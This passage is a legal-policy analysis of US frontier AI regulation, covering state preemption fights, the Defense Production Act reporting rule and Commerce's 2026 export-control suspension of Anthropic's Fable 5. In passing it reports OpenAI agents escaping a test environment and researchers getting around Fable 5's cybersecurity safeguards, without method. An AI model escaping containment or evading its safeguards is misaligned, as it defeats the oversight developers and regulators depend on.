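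A federal agency's rule can also override state law if Congress gave the agency power over the subject. In *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986), the Supreme Court refused to let the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) override state rules on how telephone companies wrote off the cost of their equipment, because Congress had left that subject to the states for local service.

President George W. Bush told state courts in a memorandum to reconsider the cases of 51 Mexican nationals so that the United States would comply with an international court's judgment. Texas refused, and the Court sided with the state in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), holding that although Bush was trying to honour a treaty obligation, neither the treaties nor any statute gave him the power to set aside the state's procedural rules.

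Presidents have more power to displace state law when they make agreements with foreign governments. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), such agreements displaced a California law that made insurers disclose their Holocaust-era policies. The White House's September accord on AI is with companies, so it offers no similar basis for displacing SB 53.

A state law can also fail because it conflicts with the Constitution directly. States may not discriminate against businesses from other states, but SB 53 treats a developer from Texas the same as one from San Francisco. Courts also sometimes strike down state laws that burden interstate commerce too heavily. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a California law on how farmers house pigs whose meat is sold in the state, even though nearly all the pork came from elsewhere.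 A similar challenge to SB 53 would therefore be weak, but it could still succeed because the justices disagreed about how heavy a burden is too heavy. Developers could also argue that compulsory disclosure violates the First Amendment, and they could raise the same objection to a federal disclosure law.

### The attempts in Congress and the December 2025 order

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have banned states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Senators turned the ban into a condition on broadband funding, because the procedure that lets budget bills pass the Senate by a simple majority is meant for provisions about money. A late compromise would have shortened the ban to five years and added more exceptions. After that deal collapsed, the Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove the ban from the bill. The margin overstates the opposition, since Senator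 Ted Cruz, the ban's main advocate, voted to remove it once he had lost.

House Republican leaders tried again that autumn to add preemption, this time to the defense authorization bill for fiscal 2026. Congress passes a defense bill almost every year, which makes it an attractive place to attach measures that could not pass alone. President Trump endorsed the idea in November, but members of both parties objected, and the final bill left preemption out.

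Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. Its text, published as the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), opens by invoking the Constitution and federal law without naming a statute. The order did not block states from passing AI laws, and in Techdirt's *Trump Pretends To Block State AI Laws; Media Pretends That's Legal* (2025), Mike Masnick criticised major news outlets for reporting that it had. According to Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Executive Order on establishing the National Policy Framework*, the order called for work with Congress on a single national standard that would override conflicting state laws, which would have been unnecessary if the president could override them himself.

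In the meantime, the order set several parts of the government to work against state laws:

- The attorney general had to set up an AI Litigation Task Force with a single job, suing states over their AI laws. The task force can bring cases, but only a judge can stop a state from enforcing its law.
- States with "onerous" AI laws would become ineligible for some money from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program, which Congress funded with $42.45 billion in 2021. The condition covers what remains after a state has paid for building networks. A state can keep its AI law and give up that money.
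- The FTC had to issue a policy statement on when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that require AI companies to alter truthful outputs. It voted 2 to 0 on July 1, 2026, to seek comment on a draft. A policy statement explains how an agency reads the law and does not itself have the force of law. The argument also fits SB 53 poorly, because publishing a safety framework doesn't change anything a model produces.
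- The FCC had to consider adopting a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. No such standard is in force, and it is doubtful that the FCC's power over communications extends to one.

The courts have not yet settled these questions. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which dealt mainly with discrimination by automated systems in decisions such as hiring and lending. Colorado replaced the Act in May 2026 before any court had ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). At the end of November it was still unclear whether the task force or the FTC's theory would lead to a ruling before Congress passed a statute. No court appears to have ruled on the broadband condition either.

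The lawsuits may have had some effect even without a judgment. Colorado's replacement Act relies mainly on notices to the public, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group that opposes preemption, complained that it removed many safety and testing requirements. But Colorado had already delayed the original Act under industry pressure, so it is hard to know how much the lawsuits mattered. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly regulating AI six months after Trump warned them not to, and Illinois enacted SB 315 the following month.

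The order doesn't change the practical advice for Larkfield. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* says companies should assume that the California and New York requirements remain fully operative.

### One national standard or several state laws

The order called for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in place of 50 conflicting state ones, and the White House repeated its call for such a standard in a legislative framework in March 2026. Levi and colleagues describe Illinois's law as part of an emerging patchwork. The worry about conflict is reasonable for AI law as a whole, which includes state rules on hiring, chatbots, deepfakes and much else. A small company selling software in every state could spend a lot on lawyers to find out which rules apply.

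The argument is weaker against the three frontier laws. They share most of their wording, and their heavier duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Larkfield can write one framework to New York's level of detail and follow the 72-hour deadline everywhere. It would still have to file two disclosure statements, notify several offices after an incident and pay for Illinois's audit, but these costs should be small compared with the cost of the training run.

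Supporters of a national standard have stronger arguments than the current paperwork burden. The state laws are similar now but may diverge. Illinois added audits within months of New York's amendment, and New York's regulator can add further reporting requirements by rule. A developer also can't sensibly train a different model for each state, so the strictest large state can end up setting terms for the whole country, including people who can't vote there. Some of the dangers also concern national security, where federal agencies have classified information and expertise that a state emergency office lacks.

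Those are reasons for Congress to pass a national standard. They are much weaker reasons to preempt state laws without one, which is roughly what the 2025 moratorium would have done. If Congress had passed it, Larkfield could have started its run this December with no enforceable duty to publish a safety framework or report a critical safety incident. Some of the strongest resistance to preemption has come from state attorneys general. In late September, a bipartisan group of 26 asked congressional leaders for federal safety testing mandates, uniform incident reporting, and a promise not to preempt state laws, according to Crowell & Moring's *State AG News* (2026).

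Rather than preempting all state rules or none, Congress could displace only the weaker ones. Representative Trahan now favours this approach, known as floor preemption, for the FRONTIER Act. Under their own laws, California and New York can let developers meet their incident-reporting duties by following an equivalent federal law, regulation or guidance document. Illinois allows the same for its whole Act, but only if the federal equivalent also requires independent audits.

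Because guidance documents qualify, if a federal agency published voluntary reporting standards, a state could designate them as equivalent to its own. If Larkfield chose to comply that way and missed a deadline in those standards, it would break state law, even though no federal law required it to report anything.

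## The 2023 reporting rule and the Defense Production Act

Neither California nor any federal agency requires Larkfield to announce its training run. Federal policy did include a compute threshold for reporting from October 30, 2023, when President Biden set one by executive order, until January 20, 2025, when President Trump revoked the order. In that time, the Commerce Department sent out one compulsory survey and proposed a permanent rule that it never finalized. The reporting requirement relied on the Defense Production Act (DPA), which Congress passed in the first months of the Korean War to get military supplies from a civilian economy.

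### What developers had to report

Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110, printed in the Federal Register (2023), gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these as broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. A company can't easily apply that definition to a model it hasn't trained yet, so the order also set numerical thresholds, which applied until Commerce chose its own.

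| Trigger | Threshold | What the company had to report |
|---|---|---|
| A general model | More than 10^26 operations in training | Training activities and plans, who holds the parameters and how they are protected, and results of red-team tests |
| A model trained mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10^23 operations in training | The same |
| A computing cluster | Theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, in one data centre, with networking faster than 100 gigabits per second | That the cluster exists, where it is and its total computing power |

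Biological sequence data means strings of DNA, RNA or protein. The threshold for models trained on it was a thousand times lower than the general one, presumably because a model can be much smaller than a chatbot and still be very good at designing proteins. ESM3, a protein model that the start-up EvolutionaryScale released in June 2024, took about 10^24 operations to train, which is ten times the biological threshold and a hundredth of the general one. According to outside estimates, no general model released while the order was in force took more than 10^26 operations, although the order also covered companies that were only planning to train such a model.

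The cluster threshold matches the general model threshold quite closely. A cluster running at its full theoretical speed of 10^20 operations per second would reach 10^26 operations in a million seconds:

10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds ≈ 11.6 days

Real clusters run slower than this, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory and from each other. At 40% utilisation, a plausible figure for a large run, the same cluster performs 4 × 10^19 useful operations per second:

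10^26 ÷ (0.4 × 10^20) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 28.9 days

So the order covered clusters large enough to cross the model threshold in about a month. Larkfield's cluster is this size. It takes about 87 days to complete its run of 3 × 10^26 operations, and it would cross the biological threshold in 42 minutes.

A cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second in 2023 needed about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each performing roughly 10^15 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. The order did not specify which precision to count. An H100 is about twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic, so a company counting that way would have reached the threshold with around 50,000 chips. The order also defined a cluster as machines in a "single datacenter", so two clusters just under the threshold in different data centres would not have triggered a cluster report, although a big enough training run across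 both would still have triggered a model report.

The order's requirement to report the results of red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model do something harmful, is its easiest part to overstate. Until the standards agency NIST issued guidance on red-teaming, a company had to report the results of any such tests it had run in four areas: helping non-state actors get biological weapons, finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, using software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication.

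The order did not require anyone to run those tests. It set no passing result, and companies did not have to wait for the government to read a report before releasing a model. Nothing in section 4.2 could have ensured that AI systems were safe before companies made them public, although the White House fact sheet published the same day claimed that these measures would. Suppose Larkfield's testers had found in 2024 that its model could guide an amateur through making a pathogen. Larkfield would have had to tell Commerce and describe anything it had done in response, but it could then have released the model the next day.

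### One survey and an unfinished rule

Developers did not have to report anything until Commerce acted on the order. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also runs export controls, issued a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024, two days before the deadline. BIS sent it to the companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop dual-use foundation models. BIS could move quickly because it already had regulations for surveying industries under the DPA. But a company that BIS had overlooked received no survey and had no duty to identify itself. The FTC's section 6(b) orders have the same weakness.

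A standing rule would have fixed that, and BIS proposed one on September 9, 2024, according to Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting Development of Advanced* (2024). The notice appeared in the Federal Register (2024) two days later. A company that met the technical conditions would have had to report every quarter on its activities in that period and its plans for the next six months. It would also have had to answer follow-up questions from BIS, as Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters* explains.

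If the rule were in force today, Larkfield's report for the second quarter of 2026 would have had to mention the run planned for December 15, assuming Larkfield had decided on it by then, and the government would have known about the run months before it began. A company that dropped below the thresholds would have had to keep filing until it had submitted seven quarterly reports confirming that nothing had changed, which takes almost two years.

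BIS also read the order broadly. In its notice, it listed four categories of information that it said section 4.2 required companies to provide, but the order contains only three. The fourth was other information about a model's safety and reliability, or about "activities or risks that present concerns to U.S. national security". BIS could have used this category to ask about an agent escaping from its test environment, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. The order's own three categories did not clearly cover this.

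The comment period closed on October 11, 2024, less than four weeks before the presidential election, and BIS had issued no final rule when Trump took office. He rescinded Biden's order that day through Executive Order 14148, according to the Congressional Research Service. Three days later he ordered agencies to review everything they had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy. BIS did not have to repeal the proposed rule because it had never taken effect.

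The government therefore appears to have collected only the answers to one survey under its only compute threshold for developers. BIS confirmed in its September 2024 notice that it had obtained information this way, but it does not appear to have published the answers or the names or number of the companies. Public sources do not show whether any company reported an alarming test result or whether any official acted on one. The quarterly reports, which would have shown how training runs were growing, never started.

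### The power to demand information

The survey relied on section 705 of the DPA (50 U.S.C. 4555). According to the text quoted in BIS's Federal Register notice, the president may act "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" to get information from any person, demand reports and records, and take sworn testimony. The information must be "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to enforce or administer the Act. This power "includes" gathering information for "industry studies" of how well American industry can support the national defense.

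The section sets two conditions for an inquiry. A responsible official must first define its scope and purpose, and the government must make sure that no federal or other responsible agency already has adequate data. The second condition is easy to meet for training runs because no agency collects the data.

A person who wilfully refuses to answer faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a frontier developer, but an executive might take the prison term more seriously than any penalty the FTC can threaten for ignoring a section 6(b) order. The government can also ask a federal court to enforce a subpoena.

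If a company asks for confidential treatment, officials may not disclose its answers unless the president determines that withholding them would be contrary to the interest of the national defense. An official who wilfully discloses them anyway risks the same maximum penalty. BIS promised to treat everything submitted under its proposed rule as confidential. These terms make companies more willing to answer candidly, but they also mean that reports under section 705 would normally be available only to the federal government, and not to customers or independent researchers, even when they concern a dangerous model.

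Section 705 also lets the president inspect a person's "premises or property". A trained model is property, so a government lawyer could argue that running the model to find out what it can do counts as inspecting it. Such testing by the government would be closer to a testing mandate than anything in Biden's order. The argument is untested, and Congress was probably thinking of factories and warehouses. Even if a court accepted it, the government would only learn what the model can do, because section 705 contains no power to delay a release during an inspection or to forbid one afterwards.

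Trump's revocation left this authority in place. In Executive Order 13603 of 2012, President Obama delegated the information power to Commerce, which passed it on to BIS. Biden's order directed Commerce to use that existing power. While section 705 remains in force, BIS could send Larkfield a survey about its training run without a new executive order or statute. The administration's policy has kept it from doing so since January 2025.

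### Does the DPA cover commercial AI models?

BIS had to connect commercial models to military supply. In its notice, it said that makers of aircraft, tanks and missile launchers use AI models to improve their equipment's manoeuvrability and accuracy, makers of satellites and radar use them to clean up signals, and cybersecurity firms use them to respond to attacks faster. It said more capable models could improve all of these products, and that other countries are building them into their own defenses. BIS concluded that the American defense industry will need such models, and that the government has to know who is developing them, and with what hardware, to decide whether to encourage more production.

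BIS had to justify collecting safety information on the same grounds. It argued that the government needs to see how developers have tested their models because a contractor cannot sensibly build an unreliable model into a weapon. It also argued that the government needs to know how models are secured, because an enemy might steal or sabotage one that the military relies on, and what dangerous capabilities they have, because adversaries may use similar models to develop weapons and American industry has to prepare for that.

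Several parts of the statute support BIS. The word "includes" suggests that industry studies are only one example of what section 705 allows. The definition of national defense extends to homeland security and protecting critical infrastructure, so a model that can attack the power grid arguably falls under the Act even if the military never uses it. BIS also had precedent, since it has surveyed industries under this power for decades, including ones that sell mostly to civilians. In 2011, amid concern about Chinese espionage, it made telecommunications companies disclose details of the foreign equipment in their networks.

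Opponents said the administration was using a supply law to regulate product safety. A House subcommittee held a hearing in March 2024 titled "White House Overreach on AI", and the DPA was one of the main complaints. Section 705 allows the president to gather information needed to administer the Act, which is mostly about having government orders filled first, directing scarce supplies and paying for new capacity. Larkfield has no defense contracts, and the government has not tried to buy anything from it. On this view, a report on whether its model can copy itself to another server has very little to do with the country's capacity to make military goods.

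The proposed rule was also permanent. A study normally has a question and an end date, but BIS wanted quarterly reports for as long as a company stayed above a threshold, which looks more like regulation. BIS called this an "ongoing assessment" of the industry. The policy statement at the start of *The Defense Production Act of 1950* (U.S. Congress, 1950) gives that description some support, because it calls for agencies to "continuously assess" the industrial base. But the statement addresses the agencies responsible for buying defense supplies, and the things it lists for them to evaluate all concern capacity: production sources, materials, skilled labour and technical staff.

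The lack of a stopping point would probably worry a judge most. The military buys cars, medicines and food, and depends on all three industries far more obviously than it depended on chatbots in 2024. If a possible military use is enough, BIS could demand quarterly safety reports from carmakers, drug companies and large farms, and Congress would have had little need to create the agencies that regulate them. The major questions doctrine would strengthen this objection, because under it courts expect clear authorization from Congress before an agency claims a power of great economic and political significance.

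No court ruled on these questions, because the order ended before a case could test it. The government's position was strongest for the survey BIS actually sent, at least for the questions about who was training large models, on what machines and with what security, since these are recognisably about industrial capacity. A standing quarterly rule is more doubtful, although the statute does mention both regulations and reports. Requiring red-team results from companies that sell nothing to the military is the hardest part to defend, and a court could have struck it out and kept the rest. A reporting threshold based on the DPA would therefore be most vulnerable on red-team results, which matter most for safety.

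### Priority contracts and allocation

Title I of the DPA lets the government give companies orders. Section 101 lets the president require a company to accept a contract that promotes the national defense and perform it before its other work. In practice, an agency puts a priority rating on an order, and the supplier must fill it ahead of unrated ones. The Defense Department places roughly 300,000 such orders in an ordinary year. Section 101 also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities. The maximum penalty for a wilful violation is a $10,000 fine and a year in prison, the same as under section 705.

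These powers let the government make companies supply things. It could place a rated order for access to Larkfield's finished model, and Larkfield would have to serve the government before its commercial customers. This power came up in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in early 2026. A safety regulator, by contrast, usually wants a company to hold a product back until someone has checked it.

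The government might try to require a safety test by placing a rated order with Larkfield for an evaluation of whether its own model can help with biological weapons. But under the regulations that govern priority orders, a company may refuse an order for a service it does not perform, and Larkfield doesn't sell evaluations. Even if it did, the government would only be buying a report. Larkfield could fulfil the contract by delivering an alarming report on time and still release the model. Rated orders also go to one supplier at a time, whereas a testing mandate has to apply to every developer above a threshold.

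Allocation comes closer to a licence. Section 101 lets the president allocate facilities "upon such conditions, and to such extent as he shall deem necessary". In April 2020, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used this power to stop companies exporting certain masks and medical gloves without its approval. Because exporting them without approval was unlawful, the approval was a licence. A president might try the same with computing power by declaring that large clusters are scarce, reserving some for defense work and letting companies use the rest only on conditions such as testing a model before release.

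FEMA, however, was dealing with a shortage. Before using Title I to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must find that it is scarce, critical and essential to the national defense. He must also find that the government cannot otherwise meet defense needs without disrupting normal distribution enough to cause appreciable hardship. A government lawyer could argue that these findings are unnecessary because computing time is a service or a facility, not a material. The allocation would still have to promote the national defense, most obviously by giving the military computing capacity it lacks. If Larkfield offered the Pentagon all the computing time it wanted, that reason for restricting the training run would disappear, however dangerous the model might be.

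Title III, the remaining operative part, provides loans, loan guarantees, purchases and subsidies for production that the national defense needs. The government could use it to pay for secure data centres, or perhaps for better tests. A company that takes the money must accept its terms, but no company has to take it. The Defense Department has stretched this title too. In July 2025 it agreed to buy $400 million of preferred stock in MP Materials, a rare-earth mining company, even though the Act does not mention buying shares, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026).

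### An Act that keeps expiring

Most of the DPA, including section 705 and the power in section 101 to set priorities and allocate supplies, expires unless Congress renews it. Congress has done so at least 53 times since 1950. The permanent provisions limit wage and price controls and forced work on chemical or biological weapons, protect companies from liability for complying with the Act, allow voluntary agreements with industry, and provide for government review of foreign investment.

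Recent renewals have been short. The expiring parts of the DPA lapsed in October 2025, and in November Congress revived them until January 30, 2026. The defense authorization act of December 2025 extended them to September 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). The service's August report still gives that date, but Congress has since moved it to December 11, 2026, in section 2004 of the Continuing Appropriations and Extensions Act, 2027, the stopgap law that funds the government this autumn. The text appears in the Congressional Record (2026) for September 1, the day the House accepted the Senate's version. The vote was 90 to 6 in the Senate and 370 to 48 in the House, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. Trump signed the law on September 2, the National Law Review reports.

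Unless Congress acts again, BIS's power to compel answers will expire on December 11, four days before Larkfield starts training. BIS could still ask Larkfield about the run, but Larkfield could ignore the request. The 2015 law that protects companies sharing cyber threat information expires on the same day, so companies could also lose an incentive to report voluntarily.

The Act's expiry date weakens any reporting duty that a president bases on section 705, because Congress could end the duty by doing nothing. A lapse can be brief, though, and Congress can renew the Act retroactively or attach another extension to the next spending bill. A reporting threshold in an ordinary statute would not lapse unless Congress gave that statute an expiry date too.

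The DPA Modernization Act of 2026 (H.R. 7688) would extend the expiring provisions to September 30, 2031. The House Financial Services Committee approved it by 41 votes to 0 on April 15. In mid-August it had no companion bill in the Senate. Most of the bill concerns loans, minerals and how agencies coordinate with each other, but a few provisions bear on AI, according to the Congressional Research Service:

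- The maximum fine for refusing to provide information would rise from $10,000 to $100,000. For a company with Larkfield's revenue this is still about a fiftieth of one percent of a year's sales.
- The president could not use the information power to collect sensitive personal information. This would hardly affect questions about computation or security, but BIS would have to be careful if it asked for records of how customers used a model.
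- The president could use the powers of Title I only to address a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. The limit is weaker than it sounds, because a president can declare a national emergency by proclamation.
- The definition of national defense would include preparing for and responding to public health emergencies. A future BIS could cite this when asking developers whether their models help people make pathogens, which would repair one of the weaker links in its 2024 argument.
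- A new subcommittee of officials would study how emerging technologies, possibly including AI, affect activities essential to national defense. It would advise and report, with no power to regulate developers.

An amendment drafted in June and posted by the House Rules Committee (2026) would also attach a rewrite of the Act to this year's defense authorization bill. It would stop the government from using Title I to control the distribution of a material in the civilian market for more than a year, though the president could extend that by up to 180 days after reporting to Congress. This limit would rule out a permanent licensing system for computing power, even if a court accepted that Title I allows one.

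The service's summary of H.R. 7688 lists no provision that settles whether section 705 covers commercial AI models. If Congress passes the bill as it stands, a future president could direct BIS to revive the 2024 proposal, and developers could raise the same objections in court. Congress could settle the question by adding a sentence to the renewal that authorizes or forbids required reports on training runs above a stated threshold.

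## Export controls and emergency economic powers

The Defense Production Act lets the government question developers and place orders with them, but it gives officials no clear way to keep a finished model off the market. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export control law instead, ordering Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using two of its models. Anthropic disabled both for every customer the same day. The controls lasted 18 days, and no court appears to have decided whether they were lawful. They relied on a power over transfers to foreigners, which is poorly suited to regulating a training run inside the United States.

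### How an export control works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) covers "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. BIS applies the Act through the Export Administration Regulations. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the item, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it.

BIS keeps a Commerce Control List of more than 3,000 items, according to LawAI. Advanced AI chips are on the list, so Nvidia needs a licence to ship them to China. Items can also be intangible, such as software and "technology", which the regulations define as information required to develop, produce or use another item. Even an unlisted item can need a licence if the exporter knows the buyer will use it for, say, a nuclear weapon.

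US export regulations treat the release of technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States as an export to that person's home country. A Texas company that emails a controlled design to Berlin has exported it, and showing the design to a German engineer in its Texas office also counts as an export to Germany, called a "deemed export". US citizens, permanent residents and people with refugee or asylum status do not count as foreign persons.

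BIS normally changes these requirements by publishing a regulation, but it can also send one company an "is informed" letter, which immediately requires that company to have a licence for a particular kind of transaction. BIS sent one to Nvidia on August 26, 2022, covering sales of certain chips to China and Russia. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that Commerce has used these unpublished letters fairly regularly for chip exports to China, and that broader public restrictions often follow.

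ECRA's penalties are far heavier than the DPA's, with up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine for a wilful violation. Congress also exempted decisions under ECRA from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, so BIS does not have to invite public comments, and companies cannot bring the usual lawsuit claiming that an agency acted arbitrarily. A company can still argue that BIS went beyond the statute or violated the Constitution.

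The regulations generally exclude software that its owner has published for anyone to use and pass on. A developer can therefore remove a model from their scope by posting its parameters online, while a model whose parameters are kept secret remains covered. This is a problem if the aim is to keep dangerous models away from foreign militaries.

### The brief control on model weights

In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, BIS added some model weights (a model's parameters) to the control list. The addition was part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which mainly limited how many advanced chips each country could buy. The new entry, 4E091, covered unpublished weights from models trained with at least 10^26 operations. Larkfield's model, trained with three times that many, would have been covered. Larkfield would generally have needed a licence to copy the weights to a data centre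 abroad, with exceptions for close allies, but it could have trained the model domestically without needing permission.

Companies had until May 15, 2025, to comply. Two days before the deadline, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. The rule's text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, although many accounts treat the announcement as the end of the rule. BIS formally removed most of the text, including the entry on weights, on November 19, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

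When Commerce acted against Anthropic in June 2026, it did not use the control on model weights that was still on the books. That control would have done little to stop ordinary customers, because they send questions to a model on someone else's servers and never receive its weights.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026. It shares an underlying model with Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and was available only to selected users (Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way around some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, and the government received a report of this.

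Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 pm on Friday, June 12. It required Anthropic to obtain an "individually-validated license" before exporting or transferring either model and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Bloomberg's account of the text in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including those Anthropic employed in the United States. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

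Americans could still legally use both models, but Anthropic switched them off for everyone because it had no quick way to tell which users were foreign. A developer that had already checked its users' citizenship or residence could have kept serving Americans, and Greenberg Traurig now advises companies to consider whether they need such checks.

The two sides disagreed about how serious the weakness was. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said Anthropic had refused the administration's earlier request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, and that other public models could find the same software flaws. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. Lutnick's letter did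 not explain the concern in enough detail for an outsider to judge.

On June 18, two Democratic and two Republican House members asked Lutnick for the legal basis and evidence for the order. In their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), they also asked whether Commerce had evaluated every model by the same standard and who would decide when to restore access. They requested answers by June 26, but Commerce does not appear to have published any.

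On June 26 Lutnick instead sent Anthropic a second letter, which let a list of "trusted partners" use Mythos 5. It also covered those partners' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. A third letter, on June 30, withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

According to Lutnick's third letter, Anthropic had promised in return to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Anthropic also announced that it had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, and that it would give the government access to frontier models before release. CAISI, the Commerce office that tests AI models, examined the safeguards and agreed that they were very strong.

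Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that the letter set no criteria for doing so and gave Anthropic no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. Anthropic therefore has good reason to keep commitments that no statute or regulation requires. Other developers cannot tell from the letter what they would have to do to keep their own models on sale.

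R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* calls the directive the preclearance regime that Trump had disclaimed in his executive order ten days earlier. That fairly describes what happened to Anthropic, but the disclaimer limited only what the order itself authorized. It did not take away any power that BIS already had under ECRA.

### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick relied on two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Section 744.22(b) of the regulations lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, part of ECRA, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

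*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) found the legal framework "at least facially plausible". Export law has long covered information as well as objects, and a model that can find and exploit software flaws has obvious military uses. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* argues that if officials thought foreigners could obtain dangerous cyber capabilities, they had reason to stop access first and debate the technical evidence later.

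The main difficulty is that an ordinary user receives only an answer. BIS said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if the user gets no technology or source code. Companies have relied on those opinions since, and BIS still had them on its website in June. BIS also explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not by itself a "release" of it, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* recounts. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. This suggests that the bill's supporters did not think BIS already had this power.

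One of the government's two possible replies is that access may eventually reveal much of what a model can do, because a foreign company can put huge numbers of questions to it and train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. The Harvard essay counters with a comparison to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that computers run, yet the regulations do not treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export.

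Rozenshtein raises a better reply, that some answers may themselves be controlled technology. If a model gives a foreign user the information needed to develop a controlled cyberweapon, the developer has plainly released that information to the user. But this theory covers only dangerous answers, so it cannot easily justify a ban on asking the model for help with a tax return. Lutnick's letter named the models without identifying any kind of answer. To defend a complete ban, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters were too weak to separate dangerous answers from harmless ones.

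The provisions Lutnick cited raise further legal problems. Section 744.22 is about particular countries, but the letter also covered a Canadian in Toronto. Commerce could respond that a Chinese intelligence officer can pose as a Canadian online, but that reasoning could make almost any control aimed at China worldwide. Section 4817 helps the government by listing, as one kind of interim control, informing a company that it needs a licence. But it applies to technologies that officials have identified through an interagency process with public notice and comment. The House members asked whether Commerce had followed the required process for these models.

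The directive had a stronger legal basis when applied to Anthropic's foreign employees, at least those who handled the weights. Rozenshtein and the Harvard essay both treat access to weights as the clearest case of releasing technology. A court could have upheld the order for those employees and struck it down for customers.

Anthropic complied with the directive, and its co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick to negotiate, weeks after the company had filed confidentially to list its shares, Fortune (2026) reported. A customer sued instead. Legion LegalTech, an American legal-technology company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5, and on June 23 it asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the directive. It argued that Commerce had exceeded its authority under ECRA and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech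 sues US* (2026).

Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so the government can argue that the court has nothing left to decide. A legally doubtful order can still work if the company needs its product back sooner than a judge can rule.

### Could Commerce stop Larkfield's training run?

Suppose Commerce sends Larkfield a similar letter on December 14, the day before its run begins, and a third of Larkfield's researchers are foreign nationals on work visas. The computers update the weights throughout the run, and the staff who check progress and save copies have access to those weights. If the letter required a licence before any foreign employee could have that access, Larkfield would have to take those employees off the project and might have to postpone the run.

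Commerce could also warn that Larkfield would need a licence before any foreigner used the finished model. Training would remain lawful, but investors might refuse to fund a model that Larkfield could sell only to Americans. BIS can therefore make a domestic run slower and less profitable without claiming power over training.

The argument for going further relies on controls over what Americans do. Section 744.6 of the regulations requires American people and companies to get a licence before "supporting" certain foreign weapons programmes or military-intelligence operations, and it defines support very broadly. LawAI notes an argument that giving someone access to an AI model could sometimes count as support. BIS would still have to connect Larkfield's run to one of those programmes or operations, and a company training a model on its own machines for its own engineers is not obviously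 supporting any of them.

The case against is simpler, and the statutory text supports it much better. ECRA defines an export as sending an item out of the United States, or releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country. Citizens and permanent residents who train a model in Texas and keep the weights there do neither. Lutnick's letter also covered "in-country" transfers, a term the regulations use for a change of user or use within a *foreign* country.

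An export-control letter could deprive Larkfield of some of its staff and most of its market, but it could not lawfully forbid the run, even if the government argued that a powerful model is likely to reach foreigners eventually through theft or sale. That argument would let BIS license American manufacturing in general, because almost every advanced product might be exported one day. Larkfield could also defeat the argument by promising to keep the model in the United States until it had a licence.

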